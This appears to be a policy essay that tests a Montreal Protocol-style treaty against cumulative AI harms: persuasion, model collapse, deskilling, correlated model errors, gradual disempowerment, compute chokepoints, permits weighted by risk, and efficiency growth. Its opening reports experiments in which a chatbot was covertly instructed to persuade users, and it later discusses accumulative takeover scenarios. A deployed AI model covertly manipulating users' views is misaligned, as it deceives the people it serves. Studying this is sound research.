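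One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added a news story and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. Even the people who did encounter the arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. This suggests that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

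Velez and colleagues also found no clear sign that the effect grew. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend. People with the most opportunities to be persuaded had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This is weak evidence against accumulation, because even the people with the most opportunities averaged fewer than two such conversations, and the margin of error is as large as the effect.

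In the follow-up to the British experiments, five to ten months after a single conversation, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Persuasion seems to fade much faster than CFCs do. If someone had a similar conversation on the same issue every seven months, and 15 per cent of the accumulated effect survived each interval, the total would level off at about 15 points (12.9 ÷ 0.85), only about 2 points more than the effect of one conversation. Weekly conversations might have a larger total effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how quickly the effect faded in the first few weeks.

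Persuasion also passes the first test only in some forms. If one company secretly instructs its chatbot to favour a policy, that company is responsible and regulators can deal with it. The harm becomes type-2b when thousands of campaigns, shops and charities each use AI to win people over. The effects of rival campaigns would partly cancel out, but the effects of businesses all urging people to spend more would not.

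Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it, so a company that deployed one could lose customers. In a close election, though, the company might still decide that a shift of 1 percentage point was worth the risk.

### Shared information and skills

AI-generated writing fits the four tests better. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Writers who could get ideas from GPT-4 produced stories that readers preferred, but those stories were more like one another. *Argument Collapse* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety in long public debates.

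The pollution of training data shows how much the fourth test depends on circumstances. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model on text generated by the previous one. Rare features disappeared first, and the output eventually became nonsense. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added the machine-made data to the original human data, and the errors stopped growing. The damage therefore builds up when machine-made text replaces human text, but levels off when enough human text remains.

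Nobody has shown that the same is true of human readers. People may learn to check sources more carefully as false material spreads. They may also stop believing accurate reports, which would be a separate harm with the same cause.

People can lose skills by making the reasonable choice to let a machine do what it does well. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than those without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

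Something similar may happen to experts. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study had no control group, so another change at the same time may explain the fall.

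People who lose a skill can often recover it with practice. Recovery may be harder for a profession if its last experienced members retire before they train anyone. The loss matters less as long as the AI keeps working.

### Reliance on the same models

When many institutions use the same model, their mistakes can happen together. Suppose each of 100 banks uses a different model, and each model makes a serious mistake on 1 per cent of days. On an average day one bank is in trouble, and the others can help. If all 100 use the same model, they are all in trouble on the same 1 per cent of days, and none can help the others. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the second system is much more dangerous.

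No bank acts recklessly here, and the shared model may even be better than the one it replaced. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that firms can make worse hiring decisions overall when they all switch to one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

Buying models from different suppliers may help less than it seems to. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

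Ordinary software has already caused failures of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The world recovered within days, partly because most computers did not run CrowdStrike's software.

### Could several small harms cause a collapse?

These harms could also make each other worse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI could destroy civilization. In the *decisive* version, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. In the *accumulative* version, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock brings it down for good. The second argument has five steps:

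1. Many different AI systems cause local problems.
2. Each problem spreads to the parts of society connected with it.
3. Problems from different sources amplify each other.
4. Institutions become less able to correct what goes wrong.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated material has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

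The background to this story is largely type-2b, but the trigger is a deliberate attack on the power grids. A treaty on cumulative harms would therefore make society more resilient but would not remove the attackers.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But world output had passed its 2019 level by 2021, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that societies cannot recover from them.

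The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to build systems that monitor for warning signs. This is sensible, but no one yet knows where the thresholds are, and Kasirzadeh leaves the method for setting them to other work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the more serious difficulty that accounts of gradual catastrophe include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows the damage. In practice, people form movements, change laws and boycott products. Many Americans, for example, gave up CFC spray cans before any ban took effect. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, but the third and fourth steps of the argument need evidence that damage builds up faster than people respond to it, and there is little such evidence so far.

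### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no shock at all. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
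3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue them more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. Humanity ends up permanently unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed itself.

Wages are an example of why the second claim matters. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because ordinary people earn money. Similarly, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them, and it would have less reason if it depended on taxes from AI companies instead.

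Each step is an ordinary decision, such as a manager letting AI choose suppliers because competitors do, or a student deciding not to learn a trade that may disappear. This is probably the clearest example of Bostrom's type-2b vulnerability among the large-scale arguments about AI, and one of the few cases where the combined harm could be as bad as his definition requires.

The third claim has drawn the most criticism. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical reply, accepts that wages may vanish but argues that people will still own the companies, the land and the AI systems. AI can invest on their behalf, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. On this view, a few people will probably become extremely powerful, rather than everyone losing power.

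Ownership may be a weaker protection than it sounds. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but in a world without wages they would have nothing to fall back on. They would depend entirely on the state to enforce their property rights. People can also keep formal control but lose real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though the king has little say over the rates or the spending. But the history of the monarchy also supports the sceptics, because kings noticed they were losing power. One was beheaded and another was driven out, and people who saw AI taking their place might resist just as fiercely.

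The critic similarly argues that even if AI produces most films and articles, people with money will decide which ones succeed. But culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces it has some influence over demand.

If the fifth claim is right and economies, states and cultures affect one another, healthy ones might also repair a damaged one. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such repairs often move the problem elsewhere. For example, a state that supports everyone who has lost their job to AI protects their incomes but gains economic power over them.

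On the sixth claim, the critic doubts that political leaders and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control, at least if their AI systems were honest with them. These people are few enough that they could coordinate. The critic guesses that, if researchers make AI reliably do what people want, everyone losing power is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

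This dispute is mostly about where the process ends. Even if a small elite kept control, most people could lose their influence through the same series of small decisions. It is harder to accept the critic's suggestion that society can wait and respond to problems as they appear. If lost influence returns as slowly as the ozone over Antarctica, waiting for clear proof would do lasting harm.

### Measuring the total

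Scientists could measure the ozone-depleting chemicals in the air, the ozone layer itself and the reaction that connected them, but no one has measured the equivalent of all three for any cumulative AI harm.

- **Jobs:** Governments count employment regularly, but a missing job does not show whether AI was responsible. The new jobs that could offset the losses are also hard to count, because standard labour statistics struggle to capture work that new technologies create, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* explains.
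- **Persuasion:** Experiments can estimate the effect of one conversation, which is a little like knowing a chemical's ODP. The total also depends on how often such conversations happen and how long their effects last.
- **Information:** Researchers could estimate how much popular material is machine-made, though detection is unreliable. A high share would not prove that people were worse informed.
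- **Skills:** Schools and employers could regularly test people without AI. Few do so in a way that allows comparison over many years.
- **Shared models:** Regulators could record which models banks and hospitals use, and test how often those models make the same mistakes.

Kulveit and colleagues propose broader indicators, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines single conversations for chatbot use that distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own. Relying on a chatbot's advice does not count as harm by itself. A measure that only added up AI use would treat a good medical explanation and a harmful delusion alike.

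AI companies hold most of the records that such studies need. Anthropic reported that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Outsiders cannot easily check a figure like this, but they can regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers, as Velez and colleagues suggest. This method is closer to air sampling. It would reveal a new political slant, but not whether the slant had changed anyone's mind.

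Researchers lack better measurements, so they have asked experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies made no extra effort. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, they still put the chance above 10 per cent for inequality and unemployment, and for four other risks.

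A "catastrophe" in that survey could mean more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is less than a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of a year's world output, so the survey gives little support to claims that cumulative harms would devastate civilization. Of the five risks it lists as most severe, false information fits the type-2b pattern well, but weapons and cyberattacks do not.

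The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave the main responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose models. One expert compared the situation to social media, where individuals spread misinformation but the platforms are "the best point of intervention". The Montreal negotiators made a similar choice when they regulated chemical companies.

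## Which AI inputs could be put on a short list?

The Montreal Protocol reached the owners of refrigerators through a few chemical companies because the owners needed something that only those companies made. CFC-12 was a *chokepoint input*, which many users need and few suppliers make. AI depends on a chain of inputs, and several of them come from even fewer companies than CFCs did. An input would suit a Montreal-style list if it met five conditions:

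- Few suppliers make it.
- Governments can count it.
- A supplier can deny it to a particular user.
- It is hard to replace with something that is not on the list.
- Its quantity tracks the harm, so that halving the input roughly halves the damage.

Substitutes for CFCs were a large part of the treaty's success because they kept food cold while doing much less damage to ozone. The fourth condition treats substitutes as a problem because a user who replaces one company's AI chip with another's can still do everything the old chip allowed, including the harmful things.

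The first three conditions largely follow *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. A large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same chip's time at once. Chips have known speeds, so their total computing power is easy to work out. These points still hold, though the market has changed since 2024.

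### Machines, factories and memory

The chain starts with machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML can increase production only gradually because it relies on specialised suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Older machines might also make advanced chips, but much less efficiently.

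An EUV machine is easy to count, easy to withhold and very hard to replace. But it also prints chips for phones and laptops, and about half of ASML's revenue comes from companies that make memory. A limit on new machines would take years to affect AI users, and it would also affect many other people.

The next input is the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC had 72.5 per cent of the market for making other companies' chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9 per cent and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. These shares cover chips of every kind. TSMC's lead is larger in advanced chips, where it had about 90 per cent of the market in 2020 and Samsung had the rest, according to figures that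 Sastry and colleagues cite. Governments could count the silicon wafers that these factories process, but the same factory can make AI chips one month and phone processors the next.

High-bandwidth memory is more closely tied to AI, since most of it goes into AI chips. It consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Only three companies make it in large amounts, and for a treaty that small number matters more than which company leads. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 per cent of the revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The research firm Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from this memory in the third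 quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion, as Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

A few companies design AI chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory. They have a small share of the market today, but a strict limit on that memory would bring them many new customers.

### AI chips and rented compute

Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Its main competitors are AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, and some are growing quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that these chips had twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. In China, where American export controls keep out Nvidia's best products, the company had 34 per cent of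 shipments in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to market data in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026).

A treaty that listed only Nvidia's chips would leave out many AI chips from other companies. Listing every chip above a certain speed would work better, particularly since TSMC makes the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Huawei's chips come mainly from SMIC, so China would have to take part.

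Adding up different chips is already routine. The research group Epoch AI converts each type into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024:

computing power = Σ (chips of each type × speed relative to an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. This calculation has the same form as the Protocol's calculated level, with the H100 in place of CFC-11. Outsiders have to estimate sales from company accounts and news reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that mostly run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. A treaty could get better numbers by requiring the makers to report, as the Protocol does.

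Unlike hairspray, chips are not used up when someone uses them. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and a limit on new sales would not remove any of them. These chips resemble the banks of CFCs in old equipment, but their owners are much easier to find.

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The companies use some of this compute themselves, but rent out much of it. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use.

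Cloud companies are useful to a regulator because they already measure each customer's use by the hour and can cut a customer off. According to the United States Studies Centre, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, suggested in 2023 that these companies should check who their customers are and what kind of computation they run. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy and finds strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits from controls on chip distribution.

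Large data centres are also visible from outside. Epoch AI has identified 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers* page. But finding out what the computers inside are doing requires the owner's records or some kind of monitoring, which could expose customers' private data and trade secrets. Partly for this reason, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any such system.

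### Hosted models, weights and data

Most people use AI through a *hosted model*, which runs on the supplier's computers and answers requests over the internet. OpenAI's products have around a billion users. There is no simple figure for market share, but computing power roughly indicates the size of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five of them used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips in December 2025. OpenAI had about 28 per cent of that, Google DeepMind 26 per cent, Anthropic 19 per cent, Meta's AI laboratory 16 per cent and SpaceXAI 10 per cent. These figures include computing used for research as well as for serving customers, and DeepMind's estimate is uncertain enough that it could rank anywhere from first to fourth.

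Hosted use is easy to count because suppliers commonly charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. Suppliers can also close accounts. Because they can read requests, they can tell a medical question from an order for a thousand fake reviews, which a chipmaker cannot do. The main weakness of controlling hosted use is that a user who loses access can often switch to an open-weight model.

Model weights are a poor candidate for a short list. Producing a leading model takes a huge industrial effort that few companies can manage, but the finished weights are a file, and nobody can count the copies. Gretzinger points out in *The Chip, Not the Code* that people have downloaded the weights of open models millions of times and run them in places the developers cannot reach. Thieves might also copy weights that a developer meant to keep secret. Training compute is easy to restrict, weights are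 nearly impossible to restrict after publication, and inference compute is somewhere in between.

Data is an even weaker candidate for a short list. Much of what developers train on comes from the public internet, so millions of people and organisations supply it and no company has a meaningful share. Some suppliers sell scarcer data, such as hand-labelled examples, a business worth an estimated $5 billion in 2023. But data is as easy to copy as weights, and developers have already collected enormous amounts of it.

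The table compares the eight candidates. "Deniable" refers to the input's direct buyer, which for an EUV machine is a chipmaker, not an AI user.

| Input | Few suppliers | Countable | Deniable | Hard to replace | Tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Yes, one for EUV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Advanced chip factories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, three | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Loosely |
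| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, until resale | Yes, if all makers' chips count | Loosely |
| Rented compute | Fairly few | Yes | Yes | Partly, since users can buy chips | Loosely |
| Hosted models | Fairly few | Yes | Yes | No | Loosely, but the supplier can see the use |
| Model weights | Few make them, anyone can copy them | No | Not after release | No | No |
| Data | No | Partly | Rarely | Partly | No |

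On the first four conditions, AI chips and the inputs used to make them do about as well as CFCs did, and in some respects better. For example, a small plant could make CFC-11 but not AI chips. The problem, shown in the last column, is that the inputs governments could control most easily are far from the harm, and control gets harder closer to the user. CFCs presented no such conflict, because the chemicals the factories made were the ones that destroyed the ozone.

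### Why compute has no equivalent of ODP

CFC-12 has an ozone depletion potential of 1.0 because of its chemistry, no matter who buys it, but the harm from an hour on an AI chip depends on how the chip is used. That hour might help design a protein for a new medicine or produce tens of thousands of fake product reviews.

The reviews take little compute to generate. A model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. A million reviews of 100 tokens each take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 chip running at a quarter of its top speed performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so one chip could generate them all in about 22 hours. At $3 an hour, that costs about $67.

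Suppose each review is worth one cent to the customer who orders it. The million reviews are then worth $10,000, and the customer could pay up to $450 an hour for the chip without losing money. Doubling or tripling the price of compute would not deter the customer.

In such a case, a limit on total compute would reduce legitimate uses but not the harm. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. A harmful use takes 2 of them, and its users would pay up to 5 per unit. Half of the compute goes to users who would pay less than 3 per unit. A treaty then cuts the supply to 50 units, which raises the price to about 3. Users who cannot pay that stop, but the harmful users keep both their units. Legitimate uses fall from 98 units to about 48, and the harmful share of the total doubles from 2 to 4 per cent.

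If the prices that users would pay were spread evenly between 0 and 6, the cut would have to remove about five-sixths of all compute before it reached the harmful use.

Limits on CFCs also left the supply to whoever would pay the most. This was an advantage for ozone, because every kilogram of a given CFC did the same damage, and the cheapest way to cut use was for the people who needed it least to give it up first. A market for compute would likewise favor the users who can pay the most, but their ability to pay has no particular connection with the harm they do.

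Making compute more expensive would sometimes help. AI-generated video takes far more computing than text, so a channel that posts a stream of cheap clips for a little advertising money might close. But a charity's translation service might also close.

The damage from nearly all compute depends on how people handle it, as it does with feedstock, the treaty's biggest leak. Sastry and colleagues write in a footnote that they expect the effects of AI to grow as people use more compute to run it, but that some uses, and even some users, could be much riskier than others.

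Lawmakers often have to regulate something measurable in place of what they care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses when this works. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to enforce than an order to drive safely. It is also a reasonable stand-in for danger, because almost any driver becomes more dangerous at a higher speed. Compute is a weaker stand-in for harm, because a hospital that doubles its use of AI to read scans does not become twice as harmful.

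### Permits weighted by risk

One response would be to give compute an artificial harm weight. Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, proposes something close to this. Its model is the European Union's carbon market, which limits total emissions and lets polluters trade permits.

The scheme has five steps:

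1. A regulator decides which training runs are "high-stakes", using the amount of compute and other signs of what the model will be able to do.
2. It sets a limit on the total compute for those runs in a given period.
3. Developers obtain permits, measured in units of compute, and can trade them.
4. Independent evaluators test each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and the results raise or lower the number of permits that the developer needs.
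5. Random audits and rising penalties make it cheaper to comply than to cheat.

Suppose two developers each want 100 units of compute. Good test results give the first a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits. The second has a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 150. If a permit costs $1 million, better safeguards save the first developer $70 million compared with the second. This gives developers a financial reason to do safety work, much as an ODP limit gave companies a reason to choose HCFC-22 over CFC-12, since they could fit more of it under the limit.

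A correct weight would solve the problem in the earlier example. If each unit of the harmful use required two permits, its users would have to pay 6 per unit, which is more than they can afford.

| | No limit | Limit of 50 | Limit of 50, harmful use counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit to the harmful use | Under 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Compute for the harmful use | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compute for other uses | 98 | 48 | 50 |

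Any weight above about 1.7 (5 ÷ 3) would be enough, so the regulator would not need to know the harm precisely. But it would need to know which 2 units were harmful. Someone who orders fake reviews can call them marketing copy, just as CFC smugglers claimed that new gas was recycled.

Christoph's multiplier applies to the developer's training run, so every later use of the model gets the same weight, whether it is designing proteins or writing reviews. That may be reasonable for the risk that a very capable model is dangerous in itself, but the training run is the wrong thing to weight for harms that build up through ordinary use.

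The weight would also be far less stable than an ODP. Chemists in different countries should get the same answer when they measure how a molecule behaves. A score for safeguards depends on which tests the evaluators choose, and developers would have millions of dollars at stake in that choice. The score can also go out of date, because a small amount of further training can make a finished model less safe. Christoph does not specify how evaluators would turn their results into a number.

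The permit scheme could borrow the Protocol's rule of using the highest figure when a chemical's ODP is uncertain. An untested model would start with the highest multiplier, and the developer would have to provide evidence for a lower one.

Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work into smaller runs to avoid the rules, but argues that banking regulators face similar difficulties when they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and that imperfect prices are better than none. The banking example also counts against the proposal, because it shows that a bad weight can steer people towards the harm. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bought large amounts of mortgage securities that the rules treated as low-risk and that turned out not to be.

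Even so, the regulator could make the scheme easier to negotiate by auctioning the permits. Christoph suggests spending the money on testing and auditing in poorer countries, which would work a little like the Multilateral Fund. The Fund has to ask governments for contributions every three years, whereas an auction would raise money from the companies.

### Why training thresholds miss everyday use

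Governments have mostly used compute as a threshold for deciding which models need extra attention. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2025 California law applies to models above 10²⁶. Developers of models above these thresholds must, among other things, assess serious risks and report certain incidents. They may still train as many models and sell as much access as they like.

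These thresholds are well suited to finding the largest developers. At a typical speed, 10²⁵ operations would keep about 10,000 H100s busy for a month, so nobody crosses the line by accident. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, which is 50 times the European threshold. (Developers rarely publish such figures now, so there have probably been larger ones.)

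Everyday use takes far less computation. Generating the million fake reviews took 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one five-hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. The reviews would not count towards the threshold however many there were, because it applies to training and generating reviews is inference.

Most AI compute is used for things other than training leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and older kinds of AI, such as the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training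 of the models it released.

If all five developers followed that pattern, the final training runs that a threshold covers would account for less than an eighth of the world's AI compute (½ × ½ × ½). This is a rough upper limit, because it combines figures from different years and assumes every developer uses compute as OpenAI does. Inference's share is probably growing as more people use AI.

Thresholds affect users indirectly. If a rule leads a developer to train its model to refuse to write scam messages, the refusal applies to everyone who uses the hosted version. Regulating a few large companies can therefore help against fraud and other misuse. But most type-2b harms come from uses that no developer would want to block. A firm that has a model answer its customers' emails, or a student who asks it to explain every homework problem, is using the product as intended. A model that meets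 the safety standards in these laws could still replace many workers.

Sastry and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every use of AI, and argue for controls on development because a few models might be extremely dangerous. They cite treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear materials as precedents for restricting the ingredients of a technology. Those treaties aim to stop a few actors from doing something terrible, whereas the ozone problem had many small causes.

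Rules that depend on a technical measure can also stop working as intended when the technology changes. In 1992, the US Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties, because it expected people to copy music on digital tape. The law's definitions left out music on computer hard drives, so a court later found that it did not cover portable MP3 players, which copied from those drives. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats compute thresholds as another measure that could fail. Developers can already improve a model's answers by letting it work for longer on each question, which shifts computing from training to use, where the thresholds do not apply.

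### Which harms might follow total compute?

Electricity is the clearest case. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A chip draws about the same power whether it is used to design a medicine or write reviews, so a limit on chips would limit the demand for electricity fairly directly. But the damage to the climate depends on whether the power comes from coal or wind, and governments can already measure and tax fuel without a list of AI inputs.

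Job losses follow compute less closely. *The AI Layoff Trap* proposes a tax on each automated task, but a limit on compute works like a tax on computing. Suppose automating either of two tasks displaces a worker who costs $100, but one task needs $3 of compute and the other needs $30. If the price of compute doubles, automating the first task costs $3 more and the second $30 more, although the harm to the displaced workers is the same. The limit would therefore slow automation mainly in jobs where AI needs a lot of compute.

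Loss of skills probably depends on how often people use AI in place of their own thinking, and a short answer can replace as much thinking as a long one. A limit on compute could even increase reliance on the same few models. If compute became scarce, small developers might close first, and their customers would move to the large ones.

How much a limit on computing would affect persuasion depends on the type of system. A chatbot conversation takes little computing, but recommender systems take a great deal. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and outside estimates from earlier that year suggest that roughly half of its AI computing went to recommendations. A limit might therefore make it more expensive to hold people's attention. But Meta would presumably cut its least profitable uses first, and those might not be the most harmful.

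Among the larger worries about AI, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their work, may be the best suited to a limit on total compute. Useful tasks contribute to it as much as harmful ones, because both make human work less necessary, so the harm weights of different uses would vary less than they do for fraud or false information. A limit would at least restrict how much work AI could do at a given level of efficiency. It would be crude, since a chip used to recommend videos replaces few workers and one used to write software may replace several. It would also sacrifice benefits, because the harm comes from the same work that makes AI useful. Under the treaty on CFCs, by contrast, the chlorine could be removed while people kept their refrigerators.

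## Would a phase-out schedule hold while AI gets cheaper?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so a given chip can do more each year. The same limit on compute would therefore allow more AI work over time.

Limits on CFCs did not weaken as technology improved, because a kilogram of CFC-12 destroys as much ozone now as it did in 1987. If a manufacturer halved the gas each refrigerator needed, the same number of refrigerators did half the damage. Most of the AI harms in question come from the work the AI does, so efficiency has a different effect. If a developer halves the compute it takes to answer a customer's email, a company can replace twice as many clerks under the same compute limit.

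### How long a cut would last

The effect is easy to calculate if the amount of AI activity is simply the listed compute multiplied by its efficiency:

activity = compute × efficiency

Suppose efficiency grows by a factor *g* every year, and a treaty cuts compute to a fraction *f* of its starting level. After *t* years, activity is *f* × *g*ᵗ times what it was at the start. It is back to its old level when that product equals 1, which gives:

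time to cancel the cut = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*g*)

For a 50 per cent cut with efficiency tripling every year, this is 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or 0.63 years. The table gives the result in months for other cases.

| Yearly growth in efficiency (*g*) | 50% cut | 75% cut | 95% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 52 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 33 |
| 13 | 3 | 6.5 | 14 |
| 60 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Each further halving of compute adds only the same delay as the one before. To keep activity constant, a treaty would have to cut compute by two-thirds every year if *g* is 3, and by 92 per cent if it is 13. The original Montreal schedule took nine years to go from a freeze to a 50 per cent cut. If compute followed that schedule and *g* were 3, activity after nine years would be nearly 10,000 times its starting level (3⁹ ÷ 2).

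The parties could raise the harm weight of compute as it became more productive, much as the Protocol lets them revise an ODP. But an adjustment under the Protocol takes about a year from proposal to effect, and efficiency would triple in that time. If the parties had a good estimate of *g*, they could instead write the expected growth into the schedule from the start.

### How fast is efficiency growing?

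*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Across all five, that cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

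This is a fall in price, which has several causes besides efficiency. Chips have become cheaper per unit of computing power, but that would not affect a treaty that counts operations. Competition is another cause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's effective price fell by 38 per cent and Anthropic's by 22 per cent in under six weeks from the start of August 2026, and that Chinese companies were in a price war of their own. Nils Lehr, a reader of the Epoch AI article, objected that investors' money also lets AI companies sell at a loss.

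Other ways of measuring prices show them falling much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of about 2.1. The difference is probably partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers prices across the market. Zhu's result also depends on the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points a year.

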